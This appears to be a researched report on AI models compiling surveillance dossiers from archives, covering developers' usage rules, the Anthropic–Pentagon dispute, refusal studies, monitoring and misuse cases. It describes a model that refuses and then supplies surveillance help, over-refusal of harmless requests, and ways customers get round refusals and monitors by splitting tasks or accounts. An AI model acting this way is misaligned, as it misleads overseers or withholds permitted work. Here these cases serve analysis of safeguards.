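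The decision to refuse a use should take into account what could happen to the people whose records are used. An irrelevant email in a lawyer's files may never affect its author, while a suspended benefit can leave someone unable to pay that month's rent. The worse the outcome, the fewer errors anyone should accept. The decision should also consider later holders of the file, since a new government or a thief may use it for something else.

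One consideration is whether the person described can contest the file. To do so, they must know it exists, see the passages behind it and reach somebody who can change the outcome before it takes effect. Sergio Ramirez learned of the false terrorist alert in his credit report only when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

The most important questions are what happens to the person and whether they can contest it, because an inaccurate file does limited damage if nobody acts on it or if its subject can correct it in time. The case for refusal is clearest when a customer picks many people without a specific reason for each and exposes them to serious consequences that they can't contest. If only one or two answers are bad, a condition on the work can often fix the problem.

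### Six cases

| Customer and archive | Who gets a file | Right to the archive | Facts extracted | What may follow | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper with released files | People with a possible link to the story | Congress ordered the release | Meetings, payments, possible crimes | Publication | A reply before publication, a correction, a libel suit |
| Lawyers under a discovery order | Nobody, if the model only sorts documents | The court's order | Whether a document is relevant | The other side reads it | The company can object, but its employees mostly can't |
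| Detectives with one phone and a warrant | One suspect | The warrant | Evidence of a particular crime | Arrest and trial | In court, with a lawyer |
| An agency reading every benefits letter | Every claimant | Claimants wrote to get help | Illness, income, who lives with whom | Loss of payments | An appeal, often after the money stops |
| An employer reading staff chats | All staff | The employer runs the chat system | Mood, complaints, plans to leave | Discipline or dismissal | Almost none if staff don't know |
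| A historian digitising secret police files | Victims, informants and officers | A law opened the files | Private lives, who informed on whom | Exposure | The living can respond, the dead can't |

A developer should accept the New York Times's work with the Epstein Files Engine. Reporters could ask the tool about anyone, which is a weak way to choose people to look into, but unproven leads stayed inside the newsroom. The volunteers behind Jikipedia published immediately, so the people in their entries had no chance to reply first.

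The lawyers' work is also acceptable as long as the model labels documents and doesn't compile files on employees. The remaining risk is that the selection includes employees' private remarks. These employees are usually not parties to the lawsuit, so someone on the company's side should remove irrelevant personal messages before handing the rest over.

Detectives searching a seized phone under a warrant have the best reason for choosing their subject, because a judge has examined it. A defence lawyer can also compare the model's summary with the messages. But the warrant gives no reason to suspect the friends and relatives whose messages are also on the phone. A developer could let the model summarise the suspect's own part in the alleged crime but have it refuse to profile the suspect's contacts or link them to other seized phones.

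Whether to refuse the benefits agency depends on what it wants from the letters. Claimants wrote to get an answer, so a model that sorts the post or finds an unanswered plea for help does what they expected. They did not expect the agency to compile a file on every claimant to look for fraud. At the error rates in the earlier example of a messaging archive, 92% of the flagged files would concern people who had done nothing wrong. The agency can reply that fraud takes money from honest claimants and that a person would check each case before stopping a payment. That check would help as long as the agency kept paying for it. An agency that already has a reason to suspect one claimant can read that claimant's letters without profiling the rest.

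An employer's reading of all staff chats is hard to justify on almost every criterion. Staff who need their wages can't freely refuse, and they can't object if they don't know about it. Searching two named people's messages after a harassment complaint is much easier to defend, particularly if the employer tells them about the search.

The historian's case is the hardest of the six. The secret police collected the material by spying, and a searchable index of names would give anyone who used it a better tool than the police had. A family could also use the index to find out who informed on a dead parent. Access rules can separate these uses, for example by letting people see their own files while leaving victims' names out of the public index. Accuracy is especially important here, because an invented name of the kind that Gardella and colleagues found could put a living person on a list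 of informants. A person should check every name against the scan before publication.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's new rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's on 20 November. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Files on individuals | Bans dossiers made to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone | Bans aggregating or profiling private or sensitive information without the person's authorisation |
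| Tracking | Bans tracking people without consent, including through data that somebody collected earlier | Bans monitoring private information without authorisation |
| Police work | Bans suggesting whom to investigate, charge or arrest, but allows legal research and analysis | Requires OpenAI's approval |
| Emotions at work | Bans inferring people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it at work and in education, with the same exception |
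| Decisions on jobs, housing or benefits | A qualified person must review the recommendation, and the individual must know that AI was involved | A human must review high-stakes actions |
| Journalism | Exempt, unless it serves a banned purpose | No exemption named |
| Government customers | Anthropic may agree different restrictions by contract | OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case |

Anthropic's ban on dossiers depends on the customer's purpose, while OpenAI's depends on whether the subject has authorised the profile. A test of purpose suits the newspaper and the historian, who don't intend to harm the people they write about, but customers with a bad purpose seldom admit it. An employer, for example, may describe the surveillance of staff as risk management. A test of authorisation is easier to apply because the customer either has permission or doesn't. But Epstein's contacts didn't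 authorise anyone to profile them, so a literal reading of OpenAI's rule would stop the newspaper, as well as the historian. OpenAI therefore either refuses much legitimate research or interprets its rule more loosely than the wording suggests.

Anthropic's policy is unclear about the detectives' use. It bans monitoring communications in police investigations, even through data collected earlier, but permits "legal research and analysis by law enforcement agencies". A summary of one suspect's chats could count as either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes a 2025 report that law enforcement agencies felt held back by Anthropic's surveillance rules. OpenAI avoids this ambiguity by deciding on each police customer in advance, but outsiders can't predict its decisions.

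Anthropic's rules allow the benefits agency's software to grant or continue a benefit without human review where the law allows it, but require a qualified person to review a recommendation to cut one. The rules don't cover internal summaries that aren't themselves the recommendation. A model could therefore turn each claimant's letters into a one-page file, and a caseworker could stop the payments based on it. Because the page made no recommendation, the rules would apparently not require the agency to tell the claimant about the AI.

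Both companies' rules would bar an employer from using a model to track the mood of a named worker. Anthropic exempts aggregated analysis, so a report on the mood of a whole department might be allowed. Anthropic's separate guidance, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, also bans using agents to monitor people's behaviour without notice or consent. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, an adviser used a hidden instruction to make an office agent report a student's job offer, which would have broken that rule.

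These texts cover what customers may do, not whether developers can enforce the rules. Their brief exceptions matter because the council must follow the standard rules, while a national government, which holds far larger archives, can negotiate its own. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft were among eight companies that agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Under that wording, the limits depend on the law and how officials interpret it.

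### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools. The tools' uses ranged from logistics to military intelligence, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

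Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

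The disagreement over surveillance was narrower than the public quarrel suggested. Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, according to New York Times reporting that The Spokesman-Review summarises. Anthropic refused to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, which relies on the same reporting, gives location and web browsing records as examples. Anthropic would therefore help analysts read intercepted messages, including some from Americans, but would not help them compile profiles from data that anyone can buy.

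Anthropic challenged the designation in court and lost. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court panel in Washington ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The ruling does not settle whether bulk analysis of Americans' data is legal. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure how they are affected.

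On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with a California court's decision on a parallel designation. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is thin evidence for a forecast. The panel's ruling stands in the meantime.

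### When the government buys the data

The Pentagon's chief technology officer responded to Anthropic's worry by saying the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Faiza Patel, writing in Just Security, argues that this reassurance depends on what officials count as surveillance, and they appear to leave out records the government buys.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of location records, and in June 2026 *Chatrie* extended that protection to much shorter periods. Government lawyers read both decisions as limits on compelling a company to produce records. In their view, an agency can buy a year of someone's location records from a willing data broker without a warrant, even though it would need one to demand the records for a single afternoon.

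The Pentagon admits to buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much. According to press reports cited by Just Security, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The reports don't show how analysts used the data.

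Patel worries that a language model lets an analyst search such data by trait, for example by asking who is likely to attend a protest against immigration raids. The model would return a list of people whom nobody had suspected of anything, based partly on guesses about their politics. The same software would also work for analysts with legitimate reasons to search this way, such as finding members of a foreign spy network.

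Patel gives a precedent for military files on Americans. During the Vietnam War, an Army programme with about 1,500 agents kept files on at least 100,000 people, or about 67 per agent. Many of those people were civil rights and anti-war activists. At the earlier estimate of 10 cents a person, the computing for 100,000 files would cost $10,000.

Existing rules leave most decisions to the agencies. A 2024 framework calls for extra care with "sensitive" purchased data, but each agency decides which data sets qualify, and may do so by judging whether a data set contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the previous administration's rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but doesn't explain how agencies should ensure it.

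The government also doesn't count programmes such as Section 702 as mass domestic surveillance, because their targets are foreigners, according to a companion article in Just Security. A contract that bans "mass domestic surveillance" without defining it could therefore allow both these programmes and the use of purchased data.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work on 28 February, two days after Anthropic's refusal. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reports that this wording could have allowed the use of personal data bought from brokers, since an agency can argue that information anyone can buy isn't private.

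OpenAI amended the contract on 2 March after a public backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the first version had been "opportunistic and sloppy", according to EFF. The new text forbids deliberately tracking Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's models.

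On paper, OpenAI obtained within days a limit much like the one the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. The published record doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the wording is weaker than it looks. EFF points to the phrases "consistent with applicable laws" and "intentionally", since the government interprets the law as allowing a great deal. Officials who searched foreigners' data and found Americans in it could say they had not tracked the Americans deliberately. Weak wording doesn't explain the clause on purchased data as well, because that clause names the practice explicitly.

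OpenAI says it relies on more than the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work. The contract also refers to surveillance laws as they stood at signing, so that a later, looser law would not widen what the Pentagon may do. But this doesn't protect against uses that current law already allows.

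OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships define the mass domestic surveillance that the company won't support. The definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" by a government of people within its jurisdiction. It also covers retaliating against people for exercising their rights, and inferring sensitive traits to disadvantage them. Under this definition, the company wouldn't support a list of likely protesters that officials used to punish them. But a programme that officials had authorised, with some limits, might not count as mass surveillance, because the definition doesn't include the number of people covered, although that is one of the most useful things to ask about.

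Both companies' terms give people outside the United States much less protection. Anthropic's contract protected Americans, and OpenAI's protects "U.S. persons and nationals". Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* argues that international agreements do little to fill the gap, because most make an exception for national security.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

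A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The Intercept obtained an updated version of OpenAI's prototype contract that included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

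OpenAI says the text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

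The records are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted the clause but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to it, and they don't show why the Pentagon wanted it. A model trained for the public may decline ordinary military questions, such as one about the range of an artillery shell, so a customer could have innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. But a single target for the refusal rate counts every refusal as a fault, so a model that declined to list likely protesters would score worse than one that complied.

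### Who should set the limit

The Pentagon appeals to democratic authority. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that "one private company" can't hold the rules and policies of the US military. OpenAI similarly argues in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Companies also revise their rules when it suits them. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security before it refused to allow two uses.

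One reply is that a supplier who turns down work isn't making policy for anyone else. Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from analysing purchased data, because within three months eight other companies had agreed to lawful use without Anthropic's conditions. This reply is weaker when there are fewer suppliers. If every capable developer refused, they would in effect impose a ban that no legislature had passed. Even Anthropic's refusal alone put some pressure on the Pentagon, which Toh and Mullins report was still struggling to remove Claude from important systems in October. They conclude that the government should rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee AI, which would reduce any company's power over the government.

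A second reply is that such surveillance is legal "only because the law has not yet caught up" with what AI can do, as Amodei wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate never took it up.

The Pentagon hasn't disclosed the scale of its purchases, and voters can't approve or reject a programme they don't know about. If the public knew what the agencies were doing, a defender of the Pentagon would have a strong argument that this kind of deadlock is part of democracy, and that a company shouldn't get its way because a bill stalled.

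Both sides can be partly right. An elected government can decide what its agencies do, and a company can decline to help, as long as the government has other ways to do the work. The supply chain designation is hard to defend on that view, because it did more than move the work to another supplier. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that expects such punishment will be more reluctant to refuse the next request, even if most voters would want it to.

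A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law. A contract protects people in the data only while the company chooses to enforce it. OpenAI can cancel its agreement if the Pentagon breaks the clause on purchased data, but someone whose movements an analyst bought and searched isn't a party to the contract and would probably never find out about the breach.

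## Whether developers can detect and refuse the work

A developer's usage rules protect Joan Pickard only if the developer can tell that a customer is breaking them. The model can decline a request as it arrives, or the developer can review all of an account's requests together and close the account. Most published tests measure only whether the model declines.

### Refusing a single request

Between March and May 2026, Hussain gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests, ranging from planning camera networks to inferring people's health or politics. ChatGPT gave substantive help on 33 of them, or 60%. In one answer, it outlined a system that would read staff email and Slack messages, flag signs that someone was about to resign, and produce a weekly report for the personnel department. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure such as cameras, but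 only two of the seven about automated monitoring.

Hussain read every answer in full and found that some began with a refusal and then helped anyway. In one, ChatGPT said it couldn't help anyone suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify the organisers of a protest. Four responses in the wider study combined a refusal with working code, and both automatic scorers that Hussain tried rated all four harmless. A developer that counts refusals by their wording would also misjudge such responses.

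Hussain chose the requests to cover a wide range of tasks and revised them after a pilot, so the 60% applies only to that set, not to surveillance requests in general. One person scored the answers, though two AI judges agreed with those scores 84.5% to 95.5% of the time across the whole study. ChatGPT's public site did not show which model was answering. Hussain asked for answers of one paragraph or a piece of code, and did not test whether they gave a builder more than a web search would.

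Other researchers met more resistance when they asked for a file on a particular person. Lin, Pi and colleagues report in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's research tool often refused. Such a request resembles doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them. The researchers then built their own software, which assembled a detailed profile, with citations, from a name alone. The paper is weak evidence of how often the products refuse, because it gives no counts and the only people profiled were members of the research team. By contrast, *Profiling for Pennies* tested a set of older models and found that most of them never refused a direct request for a profile once they could search the web.

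The three results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different products tested on different dates. They suggest that refusal depends heavily on how a request looks. "Tell me everything about this woman" looks like stalking, whereas a request to design a staff dashboard looks like ordinary software work, even if the dashboard would harm more people.

### Why refusal fails on an archive

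Work on an archive looks even more innocent. Historians, hospitals and insurers all have reason to ask a model to extract the names and dates from a letter, and a model that refused would be useless for office work. The council would make that request 600,000 times. Each reply would contain a few rows of a table, and the council would sort the rows by person in its own database, which the developer can't see. The council might also ask the model whether two records describe the same woman, but a shop removing duplicates from its mailing list asks the same kind of question.

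*Profiling for Pennies* measured how often models refuse profiling work when software divides it into steps. The researchers gave four models a standing instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, then sent each about 1,900 requests from the separate stages of their profiling agent. Three models refused none. GPT-4o refused 6.88% of the requests at the final reasoning stage, about 35 in all, and none at the other stages. Its true refusal rate may be lower, because the researchers counted unreadable output as a refusal.

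The agent in that test was profiling people from the public web, and the models tested were already old by late 2026. Newer models may be better at recognising that a task is one step in building a profile. But they need some sign of the larger purpose, and a letter about rubbish collection does not provide one.

A developer could tell its model to refuse to process any letter that mentions illness, violence or the police. That would stop the council from using the model to record Pickard's chemotherapy, but it would also stop a cancer charity from using it to sort its post.

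### What stricter refusal costs

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) measured how often six models refuse harmless requests. In August 2026 Jordan gave the models thousands of prompts from public test sets, including XSTest and FalseReject, which contain harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and HarmBench, which contains harmful ones. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only when two AI judges agreed that it was one.

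| Model | Refused in XSTest (250 harmless prompts) | Refused in FalseReject (1,187 harmless prompts) | Refused in HarmBench (191 harmful prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, including requests its filter stopped | 1.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
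| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 71.2% |

Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, as it refused fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones than Gemini 3 Flash. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol leave out requests that OpenAI's separate filter stopped, which may explain part of the gap. Opus 5 also has a filter that can block a request before the model answers, and that filter accounted for half of its refusals across all the test sets.

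FalseReject uses prompts designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary office letters would trigger far fewer. XSTest is a milder test, but even its rates would matter across a large archive. If a model refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the council's letters and emails, between 2,400 and 16,800 would go unread. The real number would probably be lower, but the refusals wouldn't be random. A model is more likely to refuse Osei's "I'll murder him" than a complaint about bins, so the missing letters would include many about violence, which a reporter investigating how the council handled domestic violence would need.

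Refusal can also hurt the people under surveillance. In an example from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a landlord makes tenants use a neighbourhood watch app and privately tells one of them to log the visitors of a Somali family. The tenant, who doesn't want to take part, asks a small OpenAI model for a way to send false "all clear" reports. The model refuses because false records could create legal trouble for the tenant. This concern has some basis, and the model offers lawful ways to deal with the landlord. But Hussain's tests show that a landlord who asked for help designing the app might well have got it.

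### Signals in the whole workload

A developer can see more by looking at all the requests a customer sends for one job. The council's job would have several unusual features, but each also appears in the jobs of customers who are doing nothing wrong.

| Signal | What the developer would see from the council | A harmless customer with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated field list | The same five questions about 600,000 different texts | A hospital coding its discharge letters |
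| Many subjects | Thousands of names, few of them famous | A parcel company reading delivery complaints |
| Sensitive fields | Illness, police visits, who lives with whom | A charity for patients |
| Bulk volume | About 420 million tokens of letters and emails within days | A newspaper digitising its back issues |
| Account identity | A public body with a paid contract | Every other council |

Few customers show all of the first four signals, so a developer that combined them could find most of those who are extracting sensitive facts about large numbers of named people. It still couldn't tell a benefits office looking for unanswered pleas for help from one looking for fraud. Account identity helps in some cases, such as when an account with no known organisation behind it starts processing another country's phone records. It helps little with a benefits office that has given its real identity.

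The last step of the work may reveal more to the developer than the earlier ones. If the council has the model write the page on Pickard, one request will contain her rent, her illness and her husband's drinking, and the developer's filter can recognise that as a dossier. But the council can avoid this without meaning to, by using ordinary database software to list her records by date.

Customers who want to hide a job can spread it over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this problem in computer crime, where an attacker gives each account a task that looks harmless by itself. A standard monitor uses a language model to score each request for suspicion from 0 to 1, using only the conversation so far. The paper proposes a monitor that keeps information from one request to the next. This could help link the parts of a divided archive,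 which would still share a field list and a style of document. But unlike a computer attack, an archive job may prove legitimate once its parts are linked, such as a hospital organizing its records.

### The alarm calculation

Abusers are probably rare among a developer's customers, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose a developer has 1 million customers, 100 of whom are compiling dossiers that its rules forbid. Its detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag 95 abusers and 9,999 other customers, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be an abuser.

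If the developer suspended every flagged account automatically, it would cut off 105 innocent customers for each abuser. A large developer could easily afford to have staff investigate every alarm first, since at an hour each, 10,100 alarms would occupy five people for a year. But an hour may not be enough, because the investigator would find letters and a field list, neither of which shows what the customer plans to do. The investigator would also have to read the letters, so a stranger at a software company would read about Pickard's chemotherapy to find out whether the council was prying into her life.

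A developer can reduce false alarms by building a more accurate detector or by applying the detector only to customers who run large extraction jobs on named people. If there are 10,000 such customers and all 100 abusers are among them, 1 in 100 of the customers checked is an abuser.

| Customers checked | Innocent customers wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
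|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 million | 1 in 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| All 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| The 10,000 with large extraction jobs | 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| The 10,000 with large extraction jobs | 1 in 10 | 95 | 990 | 9% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because innocent customers with large extraction jobs resemble abusers much more than other customers do. Narrowing the search would also miss a stalker who uploads a single person's messages.

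A developer could instead ask each of the 10,000 customers whose archive they are using, what right they have to it and what will happen to the people in it. Spending an hour on each reply would take about as much staff time as reviewing the 10,100 alarms. Some customers would lie, but a false answer would give the developer a clear reason to end the contract, which a suspicious field list does not.

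No developer has published figures that could replace the assumptions in this calculation. Developers have published accounts of cases they caught, which show what kind of customer gets noticed.

### What developers have caught

The first detailed case came in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Their users were writing sales pitches for software to monitor social media. According to the pitches, the software looked for posts about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

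OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably came from China because they were active during mainland Chinese office hours, the prompts were in Chinese, and the volume suggested people were typing by hand. OpenAI doesn't say what first drew its attention to the accounts.

ChatGPT apparently never did the monitoring. One user asked it to debug the tool's code, which mostly called Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, running on the operator's own equipment. OpenAI saw the sales pitch and the debugging, but could not see whether anyone ever ran the tool. OpenAI's full report on that period, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), adds that the people behind its two China-linked cases also used, or tried to use, models from another American AI lab. Each company would have seen only part of their activity.

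OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes more accounts with apparent links to the Chinese government, which OpenAI banned later that year. One user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare travel bookings with police records. The user asked only for the proposal, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether the system existed. Others asked about individuals, such as who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI noted that these users generally wanted help designing and promoting monitoring tools and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

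By 2026 some governments were using a commercial model for the monitoring itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) summarises the ones about surveillance. In Mali, one consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile phone operators and compiled dossiers. In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs had replaced many teams of analysts with one office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also used Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and to choose people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring.

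Anthropic banned every account it had linked to these operations, but at different stages. In June it closed an account that was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, and the platform was not yet in use. One office, however, was already producing thousands of investigations a month by the time Anthropic described it. All of these customers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so keeping the company's more powerful Fable and Mythos models from them would have made no difference.

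Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. It is seldom clear from the published summaries which of these led the company to a particular customer. This makes the detection tools hard to judge, because a case found through a partner's tip is not evidence of whether a detector works.

The reports can't show how much surveillance developers miss, either. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones, and OpenAI calls its 2025 cases a limited snapshot. The surveillance cases mostly involve foreign security services and their contractors, who often stated what they were doing in their pitches and reports. A council that reads its own letters during its own office hours gives no such signs, and neither does an employer. The criminal who used Claude Code to sort through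 stolen files also drew attention, but they were breaking into computers as well.

### Clio and summaries of usage

Anthropic has tried to reduce the need for staff to read customers' conversations. Clio, a system it described in December 2024, uses Claude to write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude titles and describes each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Staff can then see that many people are asking about, say, tax forms without opening any chats. Clio also drops any group with too few users or conversations, because a rare topic might identify someone.

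A related method, hierarchical summarisation, summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries. A person or another model can read the result to look for misuse that shows up only across many harmless-looking actions. Anthropic says it combined both methods with classifiers, which check requests and replies for harmful content, to find and ban the accounts behind an influence campaign run for profit.

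Clio would probably group the council's work under a title such as "Extract details from correspondence into tables", together with similar work by hospitals and historians. A more specific summary, such as "record residents' illnesses and household disputes", would be far more useful to an investigator and would not name anyone. Whether Clio produced it would depend on how much detail the instructions let Claude keep.

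Clio's privacy rules could also hide the cases that matter most here. If each group must contain many different users, one customer who sends millions of unusual requests may never appear in the results. An investigator would need hierarchical summaries of that account, and someone would first need a reason to look at it. Clio is therefore better at showing a developer what kinds of work its customers do than at exposing one archive holder. Pickard might also object that Clio protects the privacy of the council's clerks, while a model has already read every letter she sent.

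### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show that a supplier may know little about an archive on its own servers. In May 2025, after protests by employees and campaigners, the company said it had found no evidence that its cloud or AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own systems.

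In August the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast number of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

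Smith said the reviewers had not looked at the customer's content. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. These showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands along with AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft already had such records, but it needed journalists with sources inside the Israeli military to explain what the records meant.

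Microsoft had a good reason not to open the recordings. The promise to respect customers' content that kept it from listening to Palestinians' calls also protects hospitals and law firms that use the same servers. But the promise meant that Microsoft could enforce its rule only after somebody else had exposed the breach. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the data off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first report, well before the company acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

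### Where developers can't look

Microsoft at least had billing records for its customer. In other arrangements a developer has less, or nothing.

Some business customers have contracts that require the developer to delete requests and replies as soon as it has answered. Hospitals and banks have good reason to want this, because a copy held by the developer could be stolen. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, and the developer may keep the results. But nobody can go back over a month of deleted requests and notice that they were all about the same town, and an inspector a year later will have no record of what was asked.

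If a deployer, such as a company that sells document-review software, sends all its clients' files through one account, the developer sees a single very large customer. The developer can't distinguish a hundred law firms from one employer spying on its staff. Only the deployer can, so it needs its own monitoring.

On classified networks, the customer decides who may see what. OpenAI can see some of the Pentagon's use of its models through safety software and staff with security clearances, but those staff can't tell the public what they find.

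The developer of an open-weight model never learns that the archive exists. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests before release, but other people can alter it afterwards. The privacy that hides a police state's work from the developer also protects the victims named in the state's old files, as with the Uruguayan archive.

Open-weight models can do some extraction work about as well as commercial ones. In the test described earlier, when models read research papers one at a time, the open-weight Gemma 4 found about as many facts as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with slightly higher precision. The tool in the Peer Review case used an 8-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, although models of that size make many more extraction mistakes.

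Some customers switch models. Axios reports that Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen users move to open models when its safeguards got in their way too often.

### What refusal still achieves

A customer who loses access has to find another model, a machine to run it on and someone who can set them up. Mali's authorities already had a consultant, and a national police force can hire one. A jealous husband with a copy of his wife's messages, or a clerk who looks up a neighbour without permission, may have nobody to help. These people also tend to ask for a file on one named person, the kind of request that models are most likely to decline. Refusal is therefore most likely to stop someone with a small archive and a particular target, while workload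 monitoring can only catch jobs large enough to stand out.

Refusal does less to delay an organised group. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In mid-October 2025 a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The refusal may have delayed the operators by a few days, or not at all.

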